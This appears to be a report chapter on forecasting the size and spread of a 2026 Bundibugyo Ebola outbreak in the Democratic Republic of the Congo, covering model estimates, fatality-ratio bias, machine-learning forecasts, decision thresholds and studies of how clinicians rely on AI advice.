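Outbreaks in WHO's African region between 2017 and 2019 took a median of 8 days to detect, and the middle half took between 2 and 28 days. Mirugwe compares the Bundibugyo delay with these outbreaks and says it was well outside the historical range, but the figures don't support this. About a quarter of the outbreaks took 28 days or longer, at a time when USAID was fully funded. The 11 days from the official first case to the alert are well within the middle half. A delay of five weeks from the probable start of transmission would be slow, but not unheard of. The cuts could still have delayed detection by days or weeks, but finding out would require records of what each clinic, courier and laboratory was doing before and after 2025.

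## Forecasts of size and spread from early case data

When the laboratory in Kinshasa identified Bundibugyo virus in mid-May 2026, officials needed to know how many people were really infected, how fast the number was growing and where the virus would appear next. Within a month, research groups had published estimates of the outbreak's size ranging from about 300 to 8,000 people. Most groups used mechanistic models, which calculate or simulate how infections lead to further infections and deaths, and machine learning played a smaller part.

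### Why early counts fit many epidemics

Ascertainment is the share of true infections that reach the official count. If it stays at 20%, the count is five times too low but grows at the same rate as infections. Ascertainment usually rises in the first weeks of an outbreak, because laboratories open and teams search more villages. Suppose infections double every 10 days and ascertainment rises from 10% to 30% over 20 days. True infections grow fourfold and the official count grows twelvefold, so infections appear to double every 5.6 days.

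Mwenebitu, Areda and colleagues (2026) analyzed the Congolese government's daily situation reports on the 2026 Bundibugyo virus outbreak in *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections of Bundibugyo Virus*. Confirmed cases rose from 8 in the first report to 51 in the fifth, doubling about every day and a half. No ebolavirus spreads that fast. The count rose so quickly because laboratories were working through samples from people who had fallen ill earlier.

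Ebengo, Akilimali and colleagues (2026), in *Early epidemiological and spatial assessment of the Bundibugyo virus outbreak 2026*, used detailed case records and estimated that cases doubled about every 10 days between early May and 1 June. Even an accurate growth rate does not determine R0, the average number of people one case infects before any control measures. The link between them depends on the generation time, which is the average time from one person's infection to the infections that person causes. A common approximation is

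R0 = 1 + growth rate × generation time.

A 10-day doubling time is a growth rate of 0.069 per day. With a mean generation time of 12 days, R0 is 1.8, and with 15 days it is 2.0. These values assume that generation times vary a great deal from person to person. If they were all identical, the same growth rate would imply an R0 of 2.3 for 12 days and 2.8 for 15. R0 determines how much transmission a response has to prevent. At 1.8, preventing 45% of infections is enough to make an outbreak shrink, while at 2.8 it takes 65%.

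Delays and corrections distort the counts further. If reports arrive 10 days late and infections double every 10 days, officials see half of the current total. Global.health's *Ebola BVD* (2026), which compiles case records for the outbreak, lists many problems in the official reports. In one report, the local counts for Ituri added up to 1,706 confirmed cases, but the provincial total was 1,772. The government published no reports for 28 or 29 July. According to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), a large jump in the count on 22 July came from reconciling databases and included cases from much earlier.

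### The rising fatality ratio

The crude case fatality ratio is deaths divided by cases. It was about 23% on 13 June, according to Epistorm's *Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026), a page run by a modeling center at Northeastern University in the United States. It reached 44% on 30 July, 48.1% on 26 August and 49.5% on 2 December, according to WHO's notices, but the increase does not necessarily mean the virus became deadlier.

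The simplest explanation for a low early fatality ratio is the delay between first symptoms and death, which averaged about 11 days in earlier Bundibugyo outbreaks. While cases double every 10 days, about half of the patients who will die are still alive at the time of the calculation, so a disease that kills 33% of patients appears to kill 16%. The bias shrinks as growth slows. A rough correction is to divide deaths by the number of cases confirmed some days earlier.

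| Date | Confirmed cases | Confirmed deaths | Crude ratio | Using cases about 5 days earlier | Using cases about 10 days earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 June | 782 | 181 | 23% | 30% | 48% |
| 14 July | 2,073 | 796 | 38% | 44% | 52% |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 | 49.5% | 51% | 52% |

The June and July corrections use counts from Mwenebitu and colleagues. The December corrections interpolate between the 11,376 cases that Global.health gives for 14 November and WHO's total for 2 December. Delay explains almost the whole rise if patients typically died 10 days after entering the count, but only a small part if they died after 5 days. The true delay is probably between 5 and 10 days for patients diagnosed while alive, and zero for people diagnosed after death.

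Other causes may have contributed. In late May, officials had recorded 240 suspected or confirmed deaths, but by 3 June laboratories had confirmed only 64, since a death is hard to investigate after burial. Confirming more of the deaths later would raise the ratio, as would testing mainly the severely ill. Mwenebitu and colleagues found a ratio of 58.7% in North Kivu and 35.9% in Ituri in mid-July, and list missed mild cases and poor access to care among the possible reasons. Among infected health workers, who were probably diagnosed sooner than most people, 44 of 151 (29%) had died by 30 July.

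The December figure is not final either. WHO reported 3,512 recoveries, so about 2,800 confirmed patients had no recorded outcome. Counting unconfirmed infections could also raise or lower the fatality ratio, depending on how many of those people died. The two earlier Bundibugyo outbreaks do not settle the question, because their ratios were 30% and 50%.

### Earlier forecasts and their errors

Forecasters have made large errors even with much better data. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu from searches, missed the start of the 2009 influenza pandemic, which began in spring, outside the usual season. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that the system later overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks, at one point by a factor of more than two. Its developers had screened 50 million search terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points, so some terms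 matched by chance or because they were popular in winter. Google's changes to its search engine also altered what people typed.

The best-known Ebola projection came from the US CDC in September 2014, during the West African epidemic. *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014) projected 550,000 reported cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015 if nothing changed, or 1.4 million cases after multiplying by 2.5 to allow for unreported ones. The whole epidemic produced a little over 28,000 reported cases in three countries. But conditions did change, because aid arrived and people changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead. The paper also projected that the epidemic would decline if about 70% of patients were cared for in settings that limited transmission. The large number was a poor forecast, but it may have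 been useful as a warning, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the response.

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub provided a fairer test because, from 2020, dozens of teams submitted weekly predictions for the United States in a common format before the outcomes were known. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) found that an ensemble combining all eligible teams' forecasts was more consistently accurate than the individual models. About a third of the models did no better than a simple baseline.

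Forecasts of cases were less reliable. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 case forecasting in the US*, evaluated 9.7 million predictions made one to four weeks ahead. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, 95% prediction intervals contained the outcome less than half the time. The ensemble could not fix this, because averaging forecasts helps little when most teams miss the same change in trend. An outbreak of a new disease also starts in a growth phase, when forecasters have far less data than these teams had.

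### How many people were infected in May and June

McCabe, Ebbarnezh and colleagues at Imperial College London, WHO and Congolese institutions estimated the size of an Ebola outbreak on 27 May in two ways (*Estimation of the size of the Ebola outbreak caused by Bundibugyo virus*, 2026). One works backward from the 240 suspected or confirmed deaths. In their main scenario, they assumed that 30% of these, or 72, were due to Ebola. If the disease kills 33% of patients, 72 deaths correspond to 218 cases. With a 10-day doubling time, only about 48% of the people who would eventually die had already died, which raises the estimate to 451 cases.

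Other plausible assumptions give estimates from 306 to 2,521 cases. Raising the share of deaths due to Ebola from 30% to 100% multiplies the estimate by 3.3. Varying the fatality ratio between 26% and 40% changes it by a factor of 1.5, and varying the doubling time between 7 and 14 days changes it by a factor of 1.6. The largest source of uncertainty was therefore the share of deaths due to Ebola, which laboratories could have determined by testing more of the dead.

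The other method divides the number of infected travelers found in Uganda by the chance that a Congolese case would be found there. Three travelers and a chance of about 1 in 315 give 945 cases. The 95% interval is wide, from 196 to 2,274, because the estimate is based on only three people. McCabe and colleagues say the broad agreement between their two methods supports the conclusion that many cases were going undetected. But this agreement is weak evidence, because intervals this wide would overlap for almost any outbreak.

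The chance of 1 in 315 is also doubtful. The Oxford Martin School's *Estimating the size of an Ebola outbreak* reports that 64.7% of trips from the affected provinces to Uganda lasted less than a day. Most infected day-trippers would go home before anyone diagnosed them, so the true number of cases could be higher than the method suggests. But the patients confirmed in Uganda had gone there for medical care. If illness makes people more likely to cross the border, each case found in Uganda represents fewer cases at home. Kim, Mills and Donnelly (2026) adjusted for both effects in *Cross-border travel patterns affect magnitude estimates for the Ebola Bundibugyo epidemic* and treated their result as an upper bound.

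ECDC's *Overview of available modelling evidence to inform the scale and potential spread* (2026) describes estimates by two other groups. Epistorm based its estimate on two exported cases. Epiforecasts, which includes modelers from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, combined suspected and confirmed cases, deaths and exported cases in one model. BlueDot's *Estimating true size of the Ebola Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026) used 14 exported cases.

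| Group | Date | Estimate | Official count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistorm, cited by ECDC | About 16 May | 1.16 times the reported number (0.4 to 2.7) | 246 suspected |
| McCabe and colleagues, early version | 20 May | About 400 to 900 cases | 516 suspected |
| McCabe and colleagues | 27 May | About 280 to 2,520 cases | 1,031 suspected or confirmed |
| BlueDot | 9 June | 1,345 cases (735 to 2,255) | About half the estimate, confirmed |
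| Epiforecasts, cited by ECDC | 13 June | 2,321 to 8,011 infections | 782 confirmed |

Some of these estimates are below the official count because many suspected cases were not Ebola. By 3 June, laboratories had confirmed 381 cases, so the bottom of the range for 27 May was probably too low.

The ranges from BlueDot and Epiforecasts do not overlap, although their dates are only four days apart. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because Epiforecasts counted infected people who had not yet fallen ill. If symptoms begin a week after infection on average and infections double every 10 days, there are about 1.6 infections for every person who has fallen ill. Another part comes from the border, which Uganda closed on 21 May. When BlueDot allowed for reduced crossings, its estimate doubled to 2,689 (1,471 to 4,512). The company's main estimate implies that Uganda found 1 case in 96, three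 times the chance in the Imperial estimate. Nobody has established the true number for June, so it is impossible to say which estimate was closest.

### The US scenarios for 22 August

In *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (2026), Mooring, Koval and colleagues at the US CDC projected how large the outbreak could become in three months. Their model starts with one person infected by an animal, randomly draws how many people that person infects and when, and repeats this for everyone infected. They kept 500 simulated outbreaks that had reached 50 deaths by 24 May, with the first death no later than 24 April. They then continued each simulation to 22 August, varying the share of patients who were isolated from 24 May onward, after an average delay of two days.

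In the simulations, 65% of runs reached 20,000 cases when 20% of patients were isolated, and 94% stayed under 10,000 when 70% were isolated. Officials had counted 10 confirmed and 223 suspected deaths as of 24 May, so the researchers also ran simulations that started with 100 and 200 deaths. Starting from 200 deaths, 42% of runs reached 10,000 cases even with 70% of patients isolated.

By 22 August, the Democratic Republic of the Congo had confirmed 5,514 cases and 2,642 deaths, according to *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026), from ESCMID, a European society for infectious diseases. These figures neither confirm the 70% scenario nor refute the 65% figure, because the model projected all cases and the official count includes only confirmed ones. If laboratories had confirmed fewer than 28% of cases, the true number was above 20,000. In June they had confirmed between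 10% and 34% of infections, by the Epiforecasts estimate, and the share had probably risen by August. If there were 20,000 cases, the confirmed deaths would be only 13% of them, which is implausibly low unless many deaths were also missed.

Nobody knows what share of patients the response isolated, and it surely changed from week to week. Each scenario assumes a particular share, so the outcome can test a scenario only if that assumption held. Even then, 15% of the simulations with 20% isolation stayed under 10,000 cases, so a single outbreak of that size would not refute the model. The deaths also fit the 70% scenario less well than the cases do. Only 7% of its simulations starting from 50 deaths ended with between 2,000 and 4,000 deaths, the range that includes the confirmed number.

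ECDC criticized the model's R0, which had a median of 2.51. An estimate from the 2012 Bundibugyo outbreak was 1.37 (interval 0.85 to 2.02), and Epiforecasts put the 2026 value between 1.29 and 3.06. ECDC concluded that the model may overestimate cases, and noted that it leaves out behavior changes such as avoiding the sick. The criticism is reasonable, although a 10-day doubling time is compatible with an R0 of 2.5 if generation times vary little.

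A more basic problem is that the data hardly affected the model's R0. Mooring and colleagues report that the values after calibration were nearly identical to the ones they had put in. Their remark that the analysis gave no evidence of an unusually large R0 is true but uninformative, because a count of deaths on one date could not have revealed one. The choice of R0 greatly affects how many patients would need to be isolated. If isolation stopped all of a patient's transmission, isolating 27% of patients would be enough to halt growth at an R0 of 1.37, but at 2.51 it would take 60%.

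### Curves fitted to the July counts

Mwenebitu and colleagues fitted standard growth curves to the confirmed count up to 14 July, when it stood at 2,073, instead of simulating transmission. A Gompertz curve, in which growth slows steadily toward a ceiling, fitted best. It projected 3,508 cases by 14 January 2027, with a 95% range from 3,049 to 4,110. The country had confirmed 3,605 cases by 30 July and 5,514 by 22 August, so the count passed the upper limit more than five months early. Reconciling databases in July accounts for some of the excess, but later growth would have carried the count past the limit anyway.

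The researchers also assumed that new cases would continue at the recent average of 47.6 a day, which gave a total of 10,839 by January. The confirmed total exceeded that by 14 November.

The researchers had warned against relying on these numbers. When they refitted the Gompertz curve to shorter stretches of data, all four fits underpredicted the 14 July total, by 5.6% to 27%. A more flexible curve matched the observed counts more closely and had a ceiling above 24,000. Two months of data were compatible with a final size of 3,500 and with one above 24,000. The 95% range did not reflect this uncertainty because they calculated it from the scatter of the counts around the Gompertz curve, which assumes the curve has the right shape.

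### Predicting where the virus would appear

Forecasts of where disease would spread did better, at least at ranking places by risk. Gavi's *Could mobile phone data help predict where Ebola will spread next?* reports that Ebengo and colleagues compared phone users' movements in March 2026 with the later spread of the virus. The movements strongly predicted which health zones later reported infections, while population size alone did not. Public data on travel times also identified areas at risk with considerable accuracy, so much of the predictive power may come from the fact that nearby, well-connected places are infected first. The researchers did the analysis afterward, but they say that running it on the day of the declaration could have given officials time to prepare.

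During the outbreak, Flowminder, an organization that analyzes mobile phone data, published *Population movements from Bunia, Mongbwalu and Rwampara* (2026). It ranked the zones that received the most travelers from those three, which were at the outbreak's center. By 1 June, eight of the top ten had confirmed cases. Ten zones picked at random from the country's 519 would probably have included one or none. But the first ranking dates from 28 May, and 22 zones had reported cases by the next day, so many of the eight were probably already known to have cases when Flowminder published it. Flowminder also cautions that movement is far from the only predictor, since spread depends on whom travelers meet.

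Flowminder's warning about Kisangani, a large city in Tshopo province, is better evidence because it came before the city's first confirmed case. On 29 June, Flowminder identified Kisangani as being at relatively high risk, and the first case followed shortly afterward, according to its *Population movements from the Tshopo health zones* (2026). However, a proper score would also count the places Flowminder flagged that stayed free of the virus.

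In the summer, researchers at the French institute Inserm and Sorbonne University ranked 46 African countries by their risk of importing a case of Ebola and put 11, with 93% of the total risk, in the highest group (Cara, 2026, *Ebola : une nouvelle modélisation de l’épidémie*). Two of those 11, Kenya and Nigeria, reported imported cases in October. The chance that two countries picked at random from the 46 would both be in the highest group is about 1 in 19. But countries with busy airports are more likely to import any disease, so a list of the main air routes might have done as well. Also, the model covered travelers from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but the patient in Nigeria had recently been in Uganda, according to Global.health, and investigators had not established where she was infected.

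Epistorm's claim of success is weaker. On 18 May, Epistorm ranked western Uganda as a likely entry point and wrote that the first imported case "directly validated" the pattern, but that patient had already entered a Kampala hospital on 11 May.

### What machine learning adds

Machine learning has been more prominent in attempts to predict where outbreaks begin than in the mobility rankings, which need little or none of it. Carson Telford and colleagues at the US CDC used it to analyze 24 Ebola outbreaks between 2001 and 2022, and found that forest loss and fragmentation were among the most important predictors of location, according to Mongabay's *Can deforestation predict Ebola outbreaks?* (2026). A map of predicted risk could help officials decide where to place laboratories, but it cannot predict the year of the next outbreak. Also, 24 outbreaks are few examples for a model with many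 geographic variables.

Machine learning forecasts case counts best when it has long records to learn from. *EpiCastBench* (2026) compares 15 forecasting methods on epidemic data from many countries. Chronos-2 and TimesFM, large models trained on many kinds of time series, often had the lowest errors. Other methods were erratic. A neural network called N-BEATS had an error of 0.05 on the Belgian data, compared with 2.4 for a naive forecast, but on one Canadian dataset its error was 1,112, compared with 6.5 for the naive forecast. Officials in a new outbreak have no long record on which to test whether such a method will work for their data.

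One response, in Wei and Li's *HG-DCM*, is to train a neural network on past pandemics and use it to set the parameters of a compartmental model similar to the SIR model described earlier. This could rule out absurd forecasts when there are only a few weeks of data. Like the classifiers that Gao and colleagues trained on simulated epidemics, the network depends on the new disease resembling its training data. If the disease spreads differently from past pandemics, the network will give it parameters that suit those pandemics.

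Language models can also use information other than case counts. *Advancing real-time infectious disease forecasting using large language models* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced PandemicLLM, which takes descriptions of public health policies and new variants as input along with case data. It predicts the trend in a US state's COVID-19 hospital admissions as one of five categories, from a substantial decrease to a substantial increase. It outperformed existing models in tests on 19 months of past data from all 50 states. The US counted its hospital patients every week, but in Ituri a model of this kind would have had to work from conflicting reports, with no earlier waves to learn from.

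In a retrospective test, EpiGuard, the automated warning system described earlier, used 12 weeks of case counts to predict a rise in cyclosporiasis, an intestinal infection spread by food, before the official outbreak notice. Forecasts from competing methods stayed near the old level. Wei and colleagues present this as a single case study. Cyclosporiasis is a familiar disease that increases in the United States most summers, so the rise was easier to anticipate than the arrival of a new virus.

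*Planetary Prediction Engine* (2026) describes a system that selects its own data and builds its own models. One of its tests was to predict hotspots in three provinces during the early months of the 2026 outbreak. The tests were simulated forecasts made after the fact. No machine-learning forecast of the outbreak's size seems to have been published in advance and then scored against later counts. In *Ebola Virus Disease in the Era of One Health and Global Preparedness*, De Maria, Branda and colleagues (2026) found little robust evidence that AI tools had made a practical difference during outbreaks of Ebola and related viruses.

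## Turning uncertain predictions into public health decisions

A prediction affects an outbreak only if it changes what someone does. An official told that an unexplained illness has a 2% chance of being Ebola must still decide whether to isolate patients, restrict travel or wait for another test. The right choice depends on the probability, how much expense and disruption each step would cause, and how much harm it would prevent.

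### The action threshold

Suppose a measure costs C whether or not the threat is real, and averts a loss of L if it is real. If the probability of the threat is p, the measure averts p × L on average. It is worth taking when p × L is greater than C, or

p > C ÷ L.

The action threshold is C ÷ L, where C is the loss a measure causes and L is the loss it would avert. If C is 1 and L is 50, in money, deaths or any other common unit, the threshold is 2%.

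In the Bunia example, an official who remembered that the Xpert test misses some ebolaviruses still gave those viruses a probability of 2.2% after 20 negative results. The average loss from waiting would then be 0.022 × 50 = 1.1, slightly more than the loss from taking the measure, so the official should act. The official who treated "Ebola" as a single possibility arrived at a probability of less than one in a million, which puts the average loss from waiting below 0.00005, so this official would do nothing.

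The first official's estimate only narrowly justifies this measure, and a starting estimate based on Bundibugyo's share of past outbreaks would have given 0.8%, which is too low. But the deaths of four health workers raised the first official's estimate to 31%, and the overconfident second official's to only about 1 in 57,000. The second official would wrongly reject any measure with a threshold between those two figures.

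The table applies the rule to four kinds of measure, with invented costs.

| Measure | Cost | Loss averted if the threat is real | Threshold | Act at 2.2%? | Act at 31%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective equipment and isolation | 0.1 | 20 | 0.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Wider testing | 0.3 | 15 | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| Mass vaccination | 10 | 40 | 25% | No | Yes |
| Travel ban | 6 | 15 | 40% | No | No |

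The threshold for isolating patients and using protective equipment is low partly because officials can stop both measures when a test comes back negative. They can't undo a vaccination, and traders who lose a season's income to a travel ban don't get it back. Even isolation is safe only if patients have separate rooms, because someone with malaria could catch Ebola on a shared ward.

The loss a measure averts also depends on which measures are already in place. Contreras, Dönges and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanics of Pandemics* that control measures often overlap. If schools close, many parents stay at home anyway, so an order to work from home adds little. Suppose two measures would each avert a loss of 30 alone but only 40 together. The second then averts only 10 more, so if it costs 1, its threshold rises from 3.3% to 10%.

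### What another test is worth

Officials can often gather more information before they decide. The value of information is the average improvement in the outcome from learning something before choosing. Suppose a measure costs 1, the loss it would prevent is 50, and the probability of the threat is 2.2%. An official who must choose now will act, at a cost of 1. An official who could first learn whether the threat is real would act only if it were, at an average cost of 0.022. A perfect, instant and free test is therefore worth about 0.98, nearly as much as the measure costs.

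The same test is worth about 0.00005, or 20,000 times less, to the official who believes the probability is one in a million. Overconfidence therefore leads officials to reject both the measure and the test that would expose the mistake. Repeating the wrong test is worth almost nothing to either official, since another negative Xpert result would leave the 2.2% unchanged.

Infections continue while officials wait for a test result. Suppose that waiting makes 10 of the 50 units of loss unavoidable. At a probability of 2.2%, the expected loss from waiting is 0.022 × (1 + 10) = 0.24 units, which is less than the loss from acting immediately. At 31% it is 3.4 units, so the official should act while the laboratory runs the test. The expected losses from waiting and acting are equal at a probability of about 9%, or about 3% if a slower laboratory made 30 units unavoidable. Officials far from a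 suitable laboratory therefore have reason to act on weaker evidence than officials who can get a result overnight.

### Choosing where to test

In *Toward optimal disease surveillance with graph-based active learning*, Tsui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied how to distribute a limited number of tests across many places. Active learning uses a model's uncertainty to choose which data to collect next. The researchers represented places as points in a network and linked those with travel between them. They then simulated an outbreak from one random place until it had reached 10%, 30% or 50% of the places in the network.

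A testing program began with the infection status of one place and chose the other places to test one at a time. After each test, a statistical model estimated the probability that each untested place was infected, based on the results elsewhere in the network. The researchers scored these estimates against the places' true infection status and repeated the process from 25 starting places in each of 50 outbreaks.

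The most obvious rule is to test the place whose probability is closest to 50%. The group's own rule, Selection by Local Entropy, is instead based on the uncertainty of the places around a candidate, with closer places counting more. The general formula can include the candidate's own uncertainty, but that term had zero weight in the experiments.

No rule was best in every case. On a simple grid, the new rule did better with fewer than 30 tests because it spread them over unexplored areas. With more than 50 tests, the 50% rule did better because it traced the boundary between infected and uninfected areas. Results on a network of Italian provinces, built from mobile phone data, followed the same pattern. On a network of countries linked by air traffic, where a few hubs have most of the connections, testing the most connected places worked better, especially early in an outbreak. A rule similar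 to contact tracing, which tests the neighbors of infected places, generally gave a worse map. This result doesn't count against contact tracing itself, because its purpose is to stop transmission.

Tsui and colleagues suggest testing central places when the cause is unknown, because the spread is then hard to model. They infer this from networks where their model predicted poorly, not from simulations of an unknown disease. They also assume that tests are always accurate, every place is equally easy to reach, and the disease does not spread during testing. None of these assumptions held in Ituri. With a test that could not detect Bundibugyo, any of their rules for choosing where to test would have produced a map with no infections.

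The places where a model is most uncertain may also not be the places where a test would most help officials decide. If officials would act at a probability of 2%, they will act in a place at 50% unless a test clears it. For a given measure, a perfect test is most useful where the probability is close to the threshold, so the best place to test may have a probability near 2%. In *Optimising testing for disease surveillance with machine learning*, Stewart quotes team members who hope to give policymakers real-time recommendations. To do that, they would have to add the consequences of decisions to a method designed to draw accurate maps. *Information Theoretic Optimal Surveillance for Epidemic Prevalence in Networks* (2026) addresses the related problem of which individuals to test.

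### Where abstentions should go

When a classifier abstains on a case, the reason should determine who receives it next. If the classifier cannot distinguish malaria from typhoid, a test that separates the two is enough. If the record lacks a temperature or a date of onset, a call to the clinic will help more than a specialist would. A patient unlike any in the training data needs a broad laboratory panel and an investigator who asks about food, work and contacts. Until the cause is known, staff can take inexpensive precautions for a contagious disease.

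Passing a case to a person helps only if that person can judge it better than the AI. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues in which people also struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence, so decisions did not improve. A doctor who has only the same list of symptoms as the classifier may do no better.

Classifiers also abstain on the most patients when laboratories are busiest. Suppose a classifier sees 200 patients a day and abstains on 20% of them, and a laboratory that can test 50 samples a day tests those patients. The laboratory receives 40 samples a day and keeps up. If an outbreak brings 300 patients a day and the classifier abstains on 40%, the laboratory receives 120 samples a day and falls behind by 70. After ten days, 700 samples are waiting, and a new one will take two weeks. If infections double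 every 10 days, the outbreak will be about 2.6 times as large by the time that result arrives.

Managers could make the classifier abstain less often, but it would then give wrong answers in some cases it would otherwise have referred, and those errors would not be flagged. In the earlier example with 1,000 patients, halving the number of referrals more than doubled the error rate among the answers.

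It is better to test a few patients from each cluster than to test everyone. If half the patients in a cluster have the disease and a suitable test detects 90% of cases, five samples have a 95% chance of including at least one positive. A laboratory with 700 samples from 20 clusters could test five from each cluster in two days, then prioritize tests whose results would change a decision.

The laboratory should also test some patients whom the classifier diagnosed confidently, because the classifier may never abstain on a new disease that resembles malaria. If 5% of the confident malaria diagnoses are actually something new, a random sample of 59 patients with that diagnosis has a 95% chance of including at least one such case. The laboratory must use a test that can detect more than malaria parasites.

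### How people respond to AI advice

Most proposals for using AI in health leave the final decision to a person, so it matters how people treat wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

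| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions were staged, and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong in 30% of cases. But the order of events resembles an outbreak, because people learn to trust a classifier while it works well on familiar diseases, before a new disease arrives. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a similar pattern among 223 health professionals in a simulated diagnostic study. Correct AI advice raised their chance of a right decision tenfold (presumably the odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold), and wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without help.

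In a newer study, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 physicians conducted 260 consultations with simulated patients. They included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of cases with an AI assistant, compared with 62.3% without it. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Physicians who could not see it made the same mistake 38.8% of the time, so many of these errors came from the difficulty of the cases. The 17-point difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09). The paper's listed affiliations include the company that makes the assistant, and the physicians working without the assistant could not look anything up.

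People can also ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. Both trials used language models that are now old. A better model would give wrong advice less often, but it would have less effect on how people treat the advice.

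In an outbreak of unknown cause, it matters most whether people are still willing to say "I don't know" after getting AI advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 people. Participants answered hard questions about visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

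In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In another, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. Paying people 10 cents for each right answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one helped only a little. In the fourth experiment, researchers reminded people of the stakes before every question, and those with AI declined 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those without it.

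Film trivia is very different from medicine, and trained investigators may be more cautious. But investigators misdiagnosed several of the outbreaks described earlier because they settled on an answer too soon, even without a fluent AI system to suggest one.

According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, hedged wording made people accept AI answers less often but did not improve their accuracy, because they became warier of right and wrong answers alike. A specific warning such as "this test cannot detect Bundibugyo virus" would probably be more useful than a vague one such as "results may be uncertain", because the reader would know which conclusion to doubt and what to do next. None of these experiments tested health officials during an outbreak.

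### False reassurance and the swine flu campaign of 1976

In Bunia, the negative tests gave false reassurance, and the virus spread for about ten more days before it was identified in Kinshasa. With a 10-day doubling time, the number of infections would double in that period. Health workers also treated patients without knowing that they needed protection against an ebolavirus.

The best-known false alarm led to the US vaccination campaign of 1976. In early February, a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of a new influenza virus related to pig viruses. Experts thought it resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic. Later blood tests suggested that about 230 soldiers had caught it. In March, President Gerald Ford followed the advice of the CDC's director, David Sencer, and announced that the government would seek to vaccinate the whole population.

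Vaccination began in October, although nobody had found the virus spreading outside the base. The government suspended the campaign in December, after more than 40 million people had received the vaccine and reports had emerged of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a form of nerve damage that can cause paralysis. The vaccine caused about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 in all. No pandemic occurred, and Sencer lost his job the following year.

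Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the campaign for the government in 1978, found that most of the experts had privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. Sencer wrote of a "strong possibility" in his memorandum to his superiors, and politicians could not weigh the odds because nobody had given them a number.

The decision looks less foolish than its reputation suggests when judged against the action threshold. Suppose a pandemic would have killed 100,000 Americans, about as many as the 1957 influenza pandemic, and vaccination would have saved half of them. If the vaccine's side effects killed 30 people, then counting only deaths, the threshold was 30 ÷ 50,000, or 0.06%. The experts' lowest estimate was far above that.

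But this calculation leaves out money, staff time and trust, and it compares vaccinating everyone only with doing nothing, when the government could also have made the vaccine in the spring and stored it until the virus spread. Sencer's side replied that influenza moves too fast for a stockpile to protect people in time. Neustadt and Fineberg criticized the government for deciding on production and vaccination together. If it had separated the two decisions, officials could have used evidence from the intervening months, including a Southern Hemisphere winter without an epidemic of the new virus.

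### Acting early or protecting trust

The case for early action rests on exponential growth. Contreras and colleagues explain that if each case infects R others, a response that starts one generation of infections later faces an outbreak about R times as large. At an R of 1.8, a delay of three generations makes the outbreak nearly six times as large. Officials who wait may also need much harsher measures, and each additional measure achieves less because measures overlap.

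One argument against acting on weak evidence is that it would rarely be needed. Contreras and colleagues themselves note that most infections that cross from animals to people do not keep spreading. Jephcott told Madad that most outbreaks of unknown cause end on their own, stay within a narrow setting or respond to ordinary control measures. A ministry that mobilized fully for every cluster would spend most of its effort on outbreaks that were never going to grow. Poorly explained false alarms can also erode public trust.

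The threshold can account for both concerns. If a response team would otherwise have treated malaria patients, the harm to those patients counts as harm caused by the measure. If this raises the total from 1 unit of harm to 3, the threshold rises from 2% to 6%. If past false alarms make people ignore advice, so that a measure averts 30 units of harm instead of 50, the threshold rises from 2% to 3.3%. However, missed outbreaks also reduce trust, and estimates of the harm from each kind of error are largely guesswork.

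The record of past false alarms is a poor guide because successful control looks like overreaction, which Contreras and colleagues call the prevention paradox. When measures keep infections rare, most people know nobody who is ill and may conclude that the danger was never real. Some of the "false alarms" that critics count may therefore have been successes. The 1976 swine flu alarm was not one of them, because the virus had stopped spreading months before anyone received the vaccine.

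People disagree most about extreme losses. If the harm from a pandemic would be a million times the burden of a measure that would prevent it, the measure is justified once the probability of a pandemic exceeds one in a million, and almost any rumor meets that threshold. Supporters of precaution accept this for measures that impose little burden. Critics answer that nobody can estimate such a loss or such a probability, so the rule could justify anything. The case for acting early is much stronger for protective equipment and contact tracing, because even many false alarms would impose little burden. A travel ban or a mass vaccination needs better evidence, which officials can collect in the time gained by the less burdensome measures.

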